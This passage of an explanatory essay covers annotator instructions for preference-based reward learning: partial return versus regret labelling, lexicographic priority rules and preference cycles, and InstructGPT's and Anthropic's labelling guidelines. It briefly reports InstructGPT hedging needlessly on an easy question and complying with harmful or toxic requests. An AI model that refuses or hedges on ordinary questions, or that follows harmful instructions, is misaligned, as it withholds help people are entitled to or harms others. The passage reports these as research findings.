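People followed the partial return rule but didn't fully agree with it. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), their average rating was 4.2, compared with 6.3 for regret. An annotator can apply an instruction faithfully while thinking that it often leads to the wrong choice of clip.

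### Why better-fitting labels gave worse policies

People trained in partial return gave labels that fitted the usual formula much better than the control group's. But when the researchers used that formula to learn a reward, the trained group's labels produced near-optimal driving less often than the control group's. This result contradicts the statement in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' conclusion that all the training improved reward learning.

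They blame the undetermined constant, which can leave a van earning points for every move, with no incentive to reach its destination. Only pairs in which one clip ends early can help determine the constant, and earlier work on this game had shown that the formula needs such pairs for both endings, at the destination and at the sheep.

The researchers picked many of these pairs by hand for the display experiment. They built most clips for the training experiment from random moves, because that is closer to ordinary practice. Only 72 of the 500 pairs in the training experiment had a clip that ended early.

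To test this explanation, the researchers added 50 pairs in which one van reached its destination early and the other did not finish, and had a program label them by partial return. With these pairs, the formula produced near-optimal driving more often at every batch size. The improvement occurred with all three groups' labels, so the missing pairs do not fully explain why the trained group did worse than the control group.

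What people do without training may explain the rest. The labels from the regret group produced good driving even when the researchers fitted them with the partial return formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the values learned this way were advantages, which already account for where a move leads. The control group also leaned towards regret, so its labels may have carried some of the same information, which training people to ignore the future would have removed.

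### Applying the training to a different game

In a real project, annotators could practise only on a task whose reward someone already knows, and would then have to apply what they learned to a different task. In the third experiment, people went through the same training with the delivery van and then judged a spaceship travelling to Earth. The new game also used a grid but had different values: 5 points lost per move, 15 lost in an asteroid field, and 3 gained for a gold nugget.

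Training in partial return carried over to the new game. Training in regret had no significant effect on the answers, and the loss was slightly higher than for the control group. The researchers suspect fatigue, since people had to learn a more complicated calculation and then a second game. The regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 for the partial return group. They also rated their own skill at the calculation lower, at 4.6 compared with 6.0.

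This is modest evidence for fatigue, because 2.4 is still close to "very easy". The control group's answers already matched regret 73% of the time, so there may have been little room for improvement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of having them calculate it.

Both kinds of training led to near-optimal behaviour more often in the new game. The improvement for regret is hard to explain and may be due to chance, because the training had not made the labels fit regret any better.

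### Changing only the question

The fourth experiment left out the extra training, so that only the question differed between groups:

- **Control:** "Which path do you prefer?"
- **Partial return:** "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- **Regret:** "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Asking people about immediate outcomes moved their answers towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount, about half as much as training did. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect. Whichever question people answered, they still tended to prefer a van that had moved into a better position.

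Both questions nevertheless led to near-optimal driving more often than the control question. Even a small improvement would be worth having, since changing a question takes no extra effort, but the evidence comes from nine people per group. The researchers had planned for ten but could not find a tenth person for the regret group who passed the test in time. They excluded 33 of the 60 people they recruited, so the results describe a minority who understood the rules well.

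The researchers chose the wording by a vote among themselves. They rejected "Which path looks better, considering only exactly what happened during the path?" That was the option closest to the 2017 instruction, which told annotators to judge only what they actually witness in the clip, so the experiment did not test that instruction directly.

### A question that favoured the wrong measure

The fifth experiment added tunnels to the delivery map. A van that enters one comes out of another, chosen at random. Entering a tunnel is worth the risk far from the destination but a mistake close to it. A van that makes this mistake may still come out right beside its destination. As with a winning gamble, regret then counts against the van, but the change in expected return counts in its favour.

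The researchers again asked one group about "better decision-making", to encourage preferences based on regret. They asked another group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would consider both the rewards in the clip and the van's position at the end, and so base their preferences on the change in expected return.

Neither question moved people significantly towards its intended measure, but the question about which path to start with moved them significantly towards regret. Nobody had predicted this, and it may not recur with other people. But it shows that the writer of a question can't tell from the wording alone how it will affect the answers.

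The learned rewards improved when the researchers used the question and formula for the change in expected return. When they used the question and formula for regret, the rewards improved only in the larger batches. In the smaller batches, the rewards were no better than the control group's, and sometimes worse.

### Telling people that they are training an AI

Annotators may also answer differently because they know how their answers will be used. Christiano and colleagues told their Atari annotators at the start that they would be teaching an AI to play. Experiments with a bargaining game suggest that telling people something like this can affect how they respond.

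In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had people respond to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. They told 110 people that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told 103 others nothing about training. The first group saw a webcam icon in every round as a reminder.

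The people who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers, those of $3 or less. They might have been hoping to get better offers themselves later, so in a second experiment the researchers told 127 people that they would meet the AI themselves and 107 that only other people would. Both groups rejected more unfair offers than a control group of 101, and they did not differ significantly from each other.

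Players sacrificed little by rejecting an offer. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost them at most 15 cents. The researchers did not tell players how the AI would learn, so they had to guess what effect a rejection would have.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found the same pattern in five experiments. People who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers when they played again, even though the researchers told them their answers would no longer train anything. The second session was two or three days after the first, according to the St. Louis Post-Dispatch (2024).

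The participants' motive is unclear because the researchers did not ask for their reasons. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), a Washington University in St. Louis press release on the study, Kool says the task may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) had some people train an AI that would respond to offers. A player trying to earn the most money would accept low offers, both to collect the money and to teach the AI to accept low offers from people later. Participants rejected unfair offers instead. The researchers take this as a sign of intuition rather than deliberation, though someone could also decide after careful thought that training a fair AI is worth giving up a few cents.

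These people made choices that affected their own pay rather than comparing clips, whereas an Atari annotator judges an agent's play and gains nothing from the answer. Fairness has no obvious counterpart in Breakout. The tendency to answer like a teacher might carry over. An annotator who wants to encourage an agent may reward a good attempt that fails, and the Enduro annotators did reward progress towards passing a car. But Christiano and colleagues did not compare annotators who knew they were teaching with others who did not, so the sentence may have made no difference.

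Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite this research in arguing that comparisons, like survey answers, depend partly on how the question is asked and do not simply reveal a fixed preference.

### From a grid to video

A new question would be the easiest change to carry over to robots and video games, because it requires no knowledge of the true reward. But "immediate outcomes" has a precise meaning in the delivery game, where every coin and roadblock has a set value. A Hopper clip has no such values, so annotators would have to decide for themselves what counts as an outcome. The question might have a smaller effect there, or a different one.

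Training people to judge by regret would probably be harder with video. In the delivery game, people can count the squares to the destination, but nobody can work out the best torques for a Hopper in mid-air. The two clips in a 2017 comparison could also start in different situations, so annotators could not ignore the starting point the way people trained in regret did. Training in partial return looks easier to adapt, since annotators could practise crediting only what happens in the clip. The spaceship experiment offers some support for this, although people there still learned the value of everything on the map before they judged it.

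The failure of partial return training would probably not recur in the same form in the 2017 system, where all episodes had the same length, so the constant did no harm. The risk is greater in tasks that end when the agent succeeds. For such tasks, a project that trains annotators to ignore the future would also need enough pairs in which one clip reaches the end of the episode.

The choice of measure usually makes no difference for chatbots, because annotators compare single complete responses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their approach to become more useful as developers train language models on tasks with many steps. They also recommend testing it on robots.

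## Priority rules and tie-breakers

The 2017 guides for the Hopper, Walker and Ant each contain a priority rule, which ranks two criteria and uses the second only to break ties. For the Hopper and Walker, Christiano and colleagues put movement to the right first and used the height of the robot's centre to decide between robots that were "roughly tied". For the Ant, standing upright came first and speed to the right second.

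The Hopper instructions add that moving left is worse than not moving at all. A Hopper lying still therefore beats one that jumps high but drifts well to the left.

The rules give no figure for "roughly tied", so one annotator may ignore a lead of 5 cm and another a lead of 15 cm. They also don't specify whether "how high the center is" means average height or highest point. For two fallen Ants, annotators should prefer the robot with the higher centre according to one sentence, and the faster robot according to the next, so they might use height first and then speed, or speed alone. This case probably comes up most often early in training, when the robot can't yet stand.

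A label records only which clip won, so the database stores the same entry whether the winning robot got much further or tied on distance and was slightly higher.

### Fitting a ranked rule with one score

The simplest total score for a clip that uses both Hopper criteria is a weighted sum:

$$S=w_d\,d+w_h\,h$$

Here d is the distance the robot moves to the right in the clip, h is its average height, and the w terms are weights. A reward model can produce this score step by step, because the distance is the sum of the movements at each step, and the average height is the sum of the heights at each step divided by the number of steps.

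Suppose annotators treat any gap in distance below 0.1 m as a tie, and heights differ by up to 0.8 m. A lead of 0.1 m must then beat a height difference of 0.8 m, which requires

$$0.1\,w_d>0.8\,w_h$$

so distance needs more than eight times the weight of height. Now consider a robot that is 0.08 m ahead but 0.1 m lower. An annotator who follows the rule calls the distances tied and chooses the higher robot. In the weighted sum, with a height weight of 1, the lead is worth at least 0.64 and the height only 0.1, so the lower robot wins. With weights this far apart, a height advantage of 0.1 m can overturn only leads below 1.25 cm.

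A smaller weight on distance corrects the ranking of this pair but makes others wrong. If both weights are 1, the higher robot wins as it should, but in another pair, a robot with a clear lead of 0.3 m loses to one that is 0.4 m higher.

A weighted sum is a good substitute for the rule when one robot usually gets much further than the other, and a worse one when the robots travel similar distances. Suppose pairs differ by up to 1 m in distance and up to 0.4 m in height, and every combination of differences is equally likely. The best fixed weights count distance about 2.8 times as much as height, and they contradict the rule on about 2% of pairs. If the distances differ by at most 0.2 m, the same weights are still the best, but they contradict the rule on about 10% of pairs.

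### How "roughly tied" produces cycles

Changing the weights cannot solve the problem completely, and neither can a more complicated score. Take three Hopper clips and the same tolerance of 0.1 m:

| Clip | Distance | Height |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 m | 1.2 m |
| B | 1.08 m | 1.1 m |
| C | 1.16 m | 1.0 m |

A and B are 0.08 m apart, which counts as a tie, so A beats B on height. B and C are also 0.08 m apart, so B beats C on height. But C is 0.16 m ahead of A, which is not a tie, so C beats A on distance. An annotator who applies the rule perfectly therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

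No set of scores can reproduce these answers, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. This is true of any method that gives each clip one score and compares the scores, including Preference Transformer.

If the data contain one label for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three clips the same score. The three differences in score (A minus B, B minus C, C minus A) add up to zero, so making one prediction more confident makes at least one of the others worse. The loss is lowest when all three differences are zero, and the model then predicts every answer with a probability of 0.5.

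When some pairs are compared more often than others, the fit favours the most common comparisons. Suppose annotators compare A with B twice, B with C twice, and C with A once. The best fit ranks A above B and B above C, and predicts that A beats C with probability 0.74, even though C beats A under the rule.

Cycles could also waste labels. The three reward models in the 2017 paper each learned from a different sample of the labels, so they may break the same cycle in different places. Their disagreement would then make the system keep sending annotators clips that no score can rank correctly. Christiano and colleagues did not check whether this happened.

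### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists and economists studied such rules long before anyone used them to train robots. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) called them lexicographic semiorders. "Lexicographic" means going through the criteria in order, as a dictionary sorts words by first letter, then second. "Semiorder" means that differences below some threshold count as ties.

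In one of his examples, an employer chooses the job applicant with the higher IQ score, unless the two scores are within 3 points, in which case the employer chooses the more experienced applicant. The threshold is sensible because IQ tests are imprecise, and an annotator judging distance from a short video has the same reason to ignore small gaps. But the employer's choices can form a cycle, like the Hopper annotator's.

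To test whether people choose in cycles, Tversky asked 36 students to choose between fictional college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. His instructions resembled a priority rule with a tolerance. He told the students that intellectual ability would naturally matter most, that the other scores had some value, and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable.

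In a first session, fifteen students gave answers that fitted the expected pattern. Tversky estimated each student's threshold and invited them back to judge five new applicants, spaced to suit that threshold. Cycles appeared in 30.7% of the groups of three applicants, compared with the 19.9% he would have expected if the students had followed a consistent order with some random slips. None of the students realised that they had chosen in cycles, and a few firmly denied that they could have.

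Cycles also depended on how far apart the options were. In a test with gambles, 13 of 36 students showed the circular pattern when the chances of winning differed slightly and the payoffs differed noticeably. The number fell to 6 when Tversky made the differences in the chances larger, and to 8 when he made the differences in the payoffs smaller. For the Hopper, this suggests that cycles are most likely among clips with similar distances but clearly different heights.

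Tversky selected both the people and the options to produce cycles, so his experiments show that cycles can happen but don't measure how common they are. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor report that early replications of the gambling experiment supported him, while more recent research cast doubt on the strength of the evidence. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) describe the objection that his statistical analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference. In four later studies, Birnbaum (2010) found that most people weighed the criteria together instead of letting one take priority, and that very few showed the predicted cycles.

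If annotators also weigh the criteria together, regardless of their instructions, their labels will contain fewer cycles and a weighted sum will fit them better. But the labels will not follow the priority the researchers asked for, because a large enough advantage in height will sometimes outweigh a clear lead in distance.

Tversky also worked out which rules can never produce cycles. Suppose a person compares two clips one criterion at a time, turns each difference Δ into an advantage or disadvantage φ(Δ), and adds up the results. The first clip wins if

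$$\phi_1(\Delta_1)+\phi_2(\Delta_2)+\dots>0$$

With three or more criteria, such a rule avoids all cycles only if every φ is a straight line, which makes the rule an ordinary weighted sum. With two criteria, φ can be curved, but the curve must be the same for both criteria, apart from a change of units. The Hopper rule is an extreme case that breaks this condition, because it ignores small differences in distance but not small differences in height.

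### Removing the tolerance

A strict rule, under which the robot that travels even slightly farther wins, would produce no cycles. But two robots hardly ever travel exactly the same distance, so the tie-breaker would almost never apply.

A strict rule over continuous quantities also has no numerical representation, a classic result that Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) recall in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. The usual proof assumes that a suitable score exists and derives a contradiction:

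1. For every possible distance, a clip with a height of 1.1 m must score higher than one with a height of 1.0 m. There is a gap between the two scores.
2. The gaps for different distances cannot overlap, because every clip with the greater distance must outscore every clip with the smaller one.
3. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so every distance has a fraction of its own.
4. There are more distances than fractions. Fractions can be put in a numbered list, but the points on a line cannot.

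Because a computer stores distances with limited precision, a score can represent the priority rule in practice, but only with extreme weights. If distances are rounded to the nearest millimetre and heights differ by up to 0.8 m, distance needs more than 800 times the weight of height. A network trained on a few hundred labels is then unlikely to learn anything about height.

Fixed bands would avoid both problems. If annotators rounded each distance to the nearest 0.1 m before comparing, clips A, B and C would count as 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 m, and C would beat both others. This would prevent cycles, though two robots on either side of a boundary would count as different even if only a millimetre apart. Annotators would probably need marks on the screen to round reliably.

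The Ant rule nearly has bands already, because a robot is either upright or not. If its speed is always between 0 and 5 m/s, a reward equal to its speed, plus a bonus of 6 for being upright, ranks a motionless upright robot above a fallen one sliding at full speed. When each clip shows a robot that is either upright throughout or fallen throughout, this reward reproduces the rule exactly, except, again, when both robots have fallen and annotators compare their heights.

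### Priority between clips and priority in behaviour

Even a reward that matches the Ant rule on every pair of clips doesn't make the agent put standing upright first, because the agent maximises its total reward over many steps. It earns 6 per step if it stands still, and 10 per step while upright if it runs at 4 m/s. If running makes it spend 10% of its time on the ground, earning nothing, it still averages 9 per step, so it will run and sometimes fall. An annotator who follows the rule would prefer any clip of the agent standing still to any clip of it on the ground.

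A designer needs more than one reward to give safety or balance absolute priority over a whole run. Shakerinava and colleagues consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a plan worse than every safe plan. They show that no single reward can express this preference, but a pair of rewards can, if the agent compares plans by the first reward and uses the second only to break ties. In their example, an agent gives up a high reward to take a safer route.

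The work extends a theorem Hausner proved in 1954. It covers preferences that no single number can represent, but assumes they contain no cycles. It therefore applies to a strict priority rule but not to one that includes "roughly tied".

Giving standing absolute priority over walking would probably be a mistake for the Ant. Walking always carries some risk of falling, so the robot's best plan might be never to move. The researchers presumably wanted annotators to value standing because it helps the robot walk.

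### Which criterion decides the labels

Under a priority rule, how often annotators use each criterion depends on the clips. An untrained Hopper soon topples over, so many early clips probably show robots that have hardly moved. Annotators would call these clips tied on distance and choose the higher robot. In the 2017 schedule, a quarter of the labels came from an untrained policy, and height may have decided most of those.

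The reward model would then learn about height before it learned much about distance, and the agent would practise staying up before it had much reason to move. Once some clips showed hopping and others showed falls, more of the labels would depend on distance. If every clip eventually showed the robot hopping at about the same speed, the labels would depend mainly on height again.

This is an inference from the rule's wording, because Christiano and colleagues do not report which criterion decided the labels at any stage. If it is right, a project that stops collecting labels early could end up with a reward model that mostly reflects the tie-breaker.

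The closest evidence comes from a method in which a program applies the priority rule. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023), a person ranks several measurements by importance. A program called HERON then compares two clips on the top measurement and moves down the list until it finds a difference larger than a set margin. It discards pairs that are tied on every measurement, then fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to the remaining labels.

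The researchers set each margin to the standard deviation of that measurement in the collected data. In a traffic-light simulation with six measurements, they found that each level of the ranking decided a roughly similar share of the comparisons. This kind of margin shrinks as the clips become more alike and grows as they become more varied, which helps keep every criterion in use. With a fixed tolerance of 0.1 m, the shares would change as the robot improved. Nobody knows whether an annotator's sense of "roughly tied" is more like a margin that varies with the data or a fixed tolerance.

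Bukharin and colleagues also tested whether the order of the criteria affects behaviour. They always ranked the number of cars passing through first, then put queue length, waiting time or delay second. Policies performed much better on whichever of the three was second. When waiting time was low on the list, performance on the usual measure became unstable, possibly because the policy left some cars waiting for a long time. This is direct evidence that reordering criteria can change what an agent learns, although a program applied the order perfectly and had exact measurements.

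HERON also outperformed weighted sums in the traffic simulation, and even policies trained on the reward used to evaluate them. The researchers suggest that a weighted sum can obscure a large change in one measurement. But HERON's reward model still gives each clip a single score, so it cannot reproduce a rule with cycles any better than the 2017 model could. Its advantage probably comes from other properties of the labels, such as not depending on the scale of each measurement.

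### The Ant result

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) reports that human labels beat synthetic ones on the Ant task, and tentatively attributes this to a priority rule that told annotators to prefer an upright robot. The benchmark's true reward also includes a bonus for staying upright, but the paper reports that this bonus was less useful than the instruction.

The explanation is plausible because a robot has to stand before it can walk well. An untrained Ant flails, so any difference in speed between two clips is mostly luck, but annotators who look for an upright body can still judge the clips consistently. The reward model learns to reward standing, and the agent learns to stand, which makes walking much easier to learn. Adding rewards for useful intermediate steps like this is called reward shaping.

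The experiment cannot separate the effect of the instruction from other causes. The human result is a single run, so luck may have played a part. People may also have looked beyond the end of the clip, as they seem to have done in Enduro, but the program could not. The Ant rule combines preferences for standing and height with a tie-breaker based on speed, and any of these could have helped. The researchers did not give other annotators a different rule for the same robot.

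A controlled test would vary the instruction and the source of the labels separately:

| | Upright first, then speed | Speed only |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | Repeats the 2017 condition | Shows what people do without the priority rule |
| **Program** | Shows the effect of the rule without human judgement | Shows the effect of judging by speed alone |

Researchers would assign annotators to the rules at random, use the same number of labels and schedule in every group, and train at least five agents per group. They would measure distance travelled and time spent upright as well as the true reward. If both people and the program did better with the upright rule, the rule would be the likely cause. If people did better than the program under both rules, something else about human judgement would be responsible.

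The two groups labelled by a program would need no annotators, so researchers could run that half of the test cheaply. Bukharin and colleagues came close to doing so with their method, HERON. They tested it on an Ant in a different simulator, with ranked criteria that included whether the robot was alive and how far it had progressed towards its goal. HERON scored 1.00 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.99 for training on the true reward and 0.88 for a weighted sum of the same measurements. On the Hopper, it scored 0.78, compared with 0.86 for the true reward and 0.72 for the weighted sum. The Ant score suggests that ranked criteria can work well for this robot without any human judgement. But the researchers did not try different orders on the Ant, so the score does not show that success depends on putting uprightness first.

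### Learning several rewards and their order

Instead of forcing a ranked rule into one score, an algorithm can learn several rewards and the order in which they apply. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, developed such a method, called LORI. For each reward r, it estimates the probability that one option is significantly better than another:

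$$P(x\succ_i y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\left(r_i(x)-r_i(y)-\varepsilon_i\right)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a tolerance, ε. The number α describes how consistently people judge that criterion. LORI calculates the probability that y is significantly better in the same way, and the remaining probability, written P(x ≡ y), is the chance of a tie. After a tie, the next reward decides. With two rewards, the result is

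$$P(x\succ y)=P(x\succ_1 y)+P(x\equiv_1 y)\,P(x\succ_2 y)$$

The formula reproduces the cycle among the three Hopper clips, which a single score cannot do. With distance as the first reward (tolerance 0.1 m), height as the second (no tolerance), and α set to 50 for both, it predicts that A beats B with probability 0.73, B beats C with probability 0.73, and C beats A with probability 0.95.

LORI learns the rewards, their tolerances and their priority order from the comparisons alone. The user chooses how many rewards to allow. Hüyük and colleagues argue that a few are usually enough, because a criterion far down the list matters only when everything above it is tied.

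LORI was tested on a simulated cancer treatment. The first goal was to keep the patient's average white blood cell count above a threshold, and the second was to shrink the tumour. After training on 1,000 synthetic comparisons, LORI predicted new ones with 92.4% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for a method that learns a single reward. The program that produced the labels used LORI's formula, which gave LORI an advantage.

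Policies trained on LORI's rewards beat those trained on the single reward in 69% of comparisons, though the figure varied by about 15 percentage points across five repetitions. The small gain in accuracy fits the earlier calculation for the Hopper, where a weighted sum disagreed with the priority rule on only a few per cent of pairs when the clips were varied.

Hüyük and colleagues also applied LORI to real liver transplant decisions in the United States. They counted each transplant as a preference for the recipient over the other patients on the waiting list, which gave about 2.5 million comparisons. They described each patient by need (how long the patient would probably survive without a transplant) and benefit (how much longer the patient would probably survive with one).

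The single-reward method found a constant exchange rate, at which one day of difference in need was worth about 1.6 days of benefit. LORI found that need came first. If two patients' needs differed by more than about 65 days, no difference in benefit could make up for it. This matches the American system, which offers organs according to how sick patients are and then lets doctors turn down an offer and wait for a better match. But the true priorities are unknown, so the researchers could only check whether the result was plausible.

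Neither test involved people comparing clips of a robot. LORI assigns rewards to complete options, such as a whole course of treatment, while the 2017 system needs a reward for every step. Once the rewards are known, the agent also needs a learning algorithm that can handle several rewards in order of priority. Hüyük and colleagues used one from 1998 for their small simulation.

Much of the newer work on ranked goals takes the order as given. *Beyond the Lower Bound* (Xue, Wan and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among several options and sees a separate reward for each goal every time. *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) handles a related problem and proves better guarantees for following the order than for combining all the goals into one score, but neither paper's method learns the goals from comparisons.

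It is also easy to make mistakes when writing a ranked reward by hand. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a language model to propose scientific ideas, uses five primary and four secondary criteria. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of criteria it meets. If each criterion counts for one point, an idea that meets all five primary criteria gets 5, while one that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria gets 7. The printed formula can therefore reverse the intended priority.

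The researchers wrote the priority order for the Hopper and the Walker, so nobody needs to infer it. They lack separate labels for distance and height. Annotators could supply these by answering one question per criterion about each pair, which would take at most about twice as long. The researchers could then fit two reward models and decide for themselves how large a lead in distance should count.

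## Guidelines for text comparisons and for machine annotators

Most comparisons today are between texts. An annotator reads a request to a chatbot and two responses, and chooses the better one. Each response counts as a single action, so the reward model gives it one score and does not need to divide credit among steps, as it would for a clip. Both responses answer the same request, so neither benefits from a better starting point.

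Criteria for comparing text are harder to apply than criteria for comparing clips. An annotator can see which Hopper moved further right, but has to judge which response is more helpful. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues cite agreement rates as low as about 65% between people comparing the same responses. They attribute much of the disagreement to missing context. For example, the better answer to "Why is the sky blue?" depends on whether the reader wants a scientific explanation or one for a five-year-old.

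### The priority order in InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which continues text, into InstructGPT, which follows requests. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each request, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs. The researchers fitted a reward model to these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, then trained the language model to maximise the predicted reward.

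The annotators judged whether responses were helpful, truthful and harmless. Their instructions put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because the researchers cared most about these.

Suppose a user asks for a fake product review, and one response is a convincing review while the other declines. Labelers following the training instructions should prefer the review, but labelers following the evaluation instructions should probably prefer the refusal. The reward model learned only from labels made under the training instructions.

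The researchers knew about this mismatch. They postponed the decisions needed to train a model to refuse requests, since how harmful a text is depends on how it is used. Toxic sentences, for example, can help train a filter that detects toxicity. A model trained to refuse requests might also refuse innocent ones.

The trained model behaved as the training order would suggest. Ouyang and colleagues report that in most cases it followed the user's instruction even if that could lead to harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. But annotators in the final evaluation preferred its responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, presumably because the criteria rarely conflict in ordinary requests. The researchers did not train a second model on labels that followed the evaluation order, so it is unknown how much of the harmful behaviour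 came from the training order.

The evaluation order also had an exception for a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless. Annotators were to choose that response unless it was about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. "Only slightly less" is a tolerance, like "roughly tied" in the Hopper guide, and can produce cycles in the same way.

When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspect that it hedged like this partly because they had told annotators to reward "epistemic humility", meaning honesty about uncertainty. The annotators may then have favoured cautious answers even to easy questions. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by removing the instruction.

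During the project, the researchers stopped asking annotators whether a response was "potentially harmful", because answering required too much speculation about how somebody might use the response. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the text contained violent content or insulted a protected group. Like the 2017 rule about judging only what a clip shows, the change limited annotators to judging the text itself.

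### Anthropic's looser instructions

Other developers have left more to the annotator. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, collected an early set of comparisons, it largely let crowd workers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It hoped that varied data would be as valuable as a smaller set checked more carefully (quoted in Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*).

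Anthropic later used a list of written principles in a method called Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares responses. According to the company's description, the model draws one principle from the list for each comparison. The description includes no order of priority among the principles.

Suppose that three principles about harm favour response A and one about helpfulness favours response B. If the model draws each principle equally often and applies it perfectly, A wins 75% of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry fit puts A's score about 1.1 above B's. With one principle on each side, the scores would be equal. The number of principles on each side therefore acts as a priority order, whether or not the writer of the list intended it.

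### When principles conflict

Buyl and his co-workers call the freedom that instructions leave to annotators "alignment discretion", and compare it to a judge's freedom in applying the law. To measure it, they took 21 principles from an earlier project, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". They then had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, decide for each principle which of two responses fitted it better, or whether neither did. Each pair falls into one of three groups:

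- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one response and some favour the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

The researchers applied this to two public datasets of human comparisons, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. About 15% to 20% of pairs were conflicts. Buyl and colleagues used these to infer which principles the annotators put first. If c and c′ are two conflicting principles, the estimated probability that the annotator sides with c is

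$$P(c\text{ wins over }c')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_c-w_{c'})}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with principles in place of clips. The weight w measures a principle's priority. In HH-RLHF, the human annotators gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom. No principle won every conflict, so the annotators were not applying these principles in a strict order of priority.

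The researchers also counted how often annotators chose against a consensus, and they call this rate arbitrariness. The table shows this rate and the share of principle pairs that an annotator ranked in the opposite order to the human annotators. The ranges cover two reward models.

| Annotator | Against consensus, HH-RLHF | Against consensus, PKU | Order differs from humans, HH-RLHF | Order differs from humans, PKU |
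|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward models trained on the dataset | 22–23% | 13–14% | 14–21% | 16% |
| Llama-3 8B, trained with those reward models | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

The reward models learned the human order fairly well, but the language model trained with them did not, and its figures hardly changed from before the training. However, the researchers tested the language model by asking it to compare two responses, not by examining what it wrote. Llama-3 may have been bad at such comparisons, since on HH-RLHF it agreed with the consensus less often than a coin flip would.

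The human figures should also be read with caution. GPT-4o's near-perfect score shows only that its own judgments agreed with one another. More importantly, the 21 principles came from a different project, and neither dataset has a complete list of the principles behind it, so an annotator who went against a "consensus" may have been following some other sensible criterion.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes such answers as misreading or ignoring the text of the principles. That does not quite fit people who were working from other instructions. The paper's broader point that annotators can enforce principles that differ from the written ones still holds for any project that never compares its labels with its guidelines.

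### Applying a rubric or giving an opinion

Instructions can ask annotators to apply somebody else's standard or to give their own opinion. *CommunityBench* (2026), a test of whether models can serve particular online communities, had three annotators judge each pair of responses solely by a written profile of a community and told them to avoid personal bias.

Meta did the reverse for its Community Alignment dataset and asked annotators only for their personal opinions, so two people could disagree without either being wrong. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so researchers can see how opinions are distributed. If only one person had judged each set, a minority opinion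 would have looked like a mistake.

Asking annotators for their opinions is not enough if the responses they compare are all alike. When a user is struggling with a loss, some annotators might prefer a response that draws on their faith, and others might prefer secular comfort. If both responses are secular, the label cannot show which kind an annotator prefers. Likewise, if every clip shows a Hopper moving at the same speed, the labels cannot show which speed annotators prefer.

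To test how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four responses, three of which the researchers had selected to represent different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests. Nearly all the models' English responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of the human preferences.

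Averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four responses from a single model contained at least one with traditional values. When a prompt told the model to write four responses representing "diverse values", 60% did. So the instructions to the model that writes the responses also affect what can be learned from the labels.

Which kind of instruction is better depends on the purpose. The 2017 contractors had to apply a rule because the researchers already knew what they wanted the robots to do. Asking for opinions suits questions where the developer has no right answer in mind, but somebody then has to decide how to combine them. A project that asks annotators for "the better response" without saying whether to apply a rule or give an opinion may get a mixture of both.

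### Preference labels as survey answers

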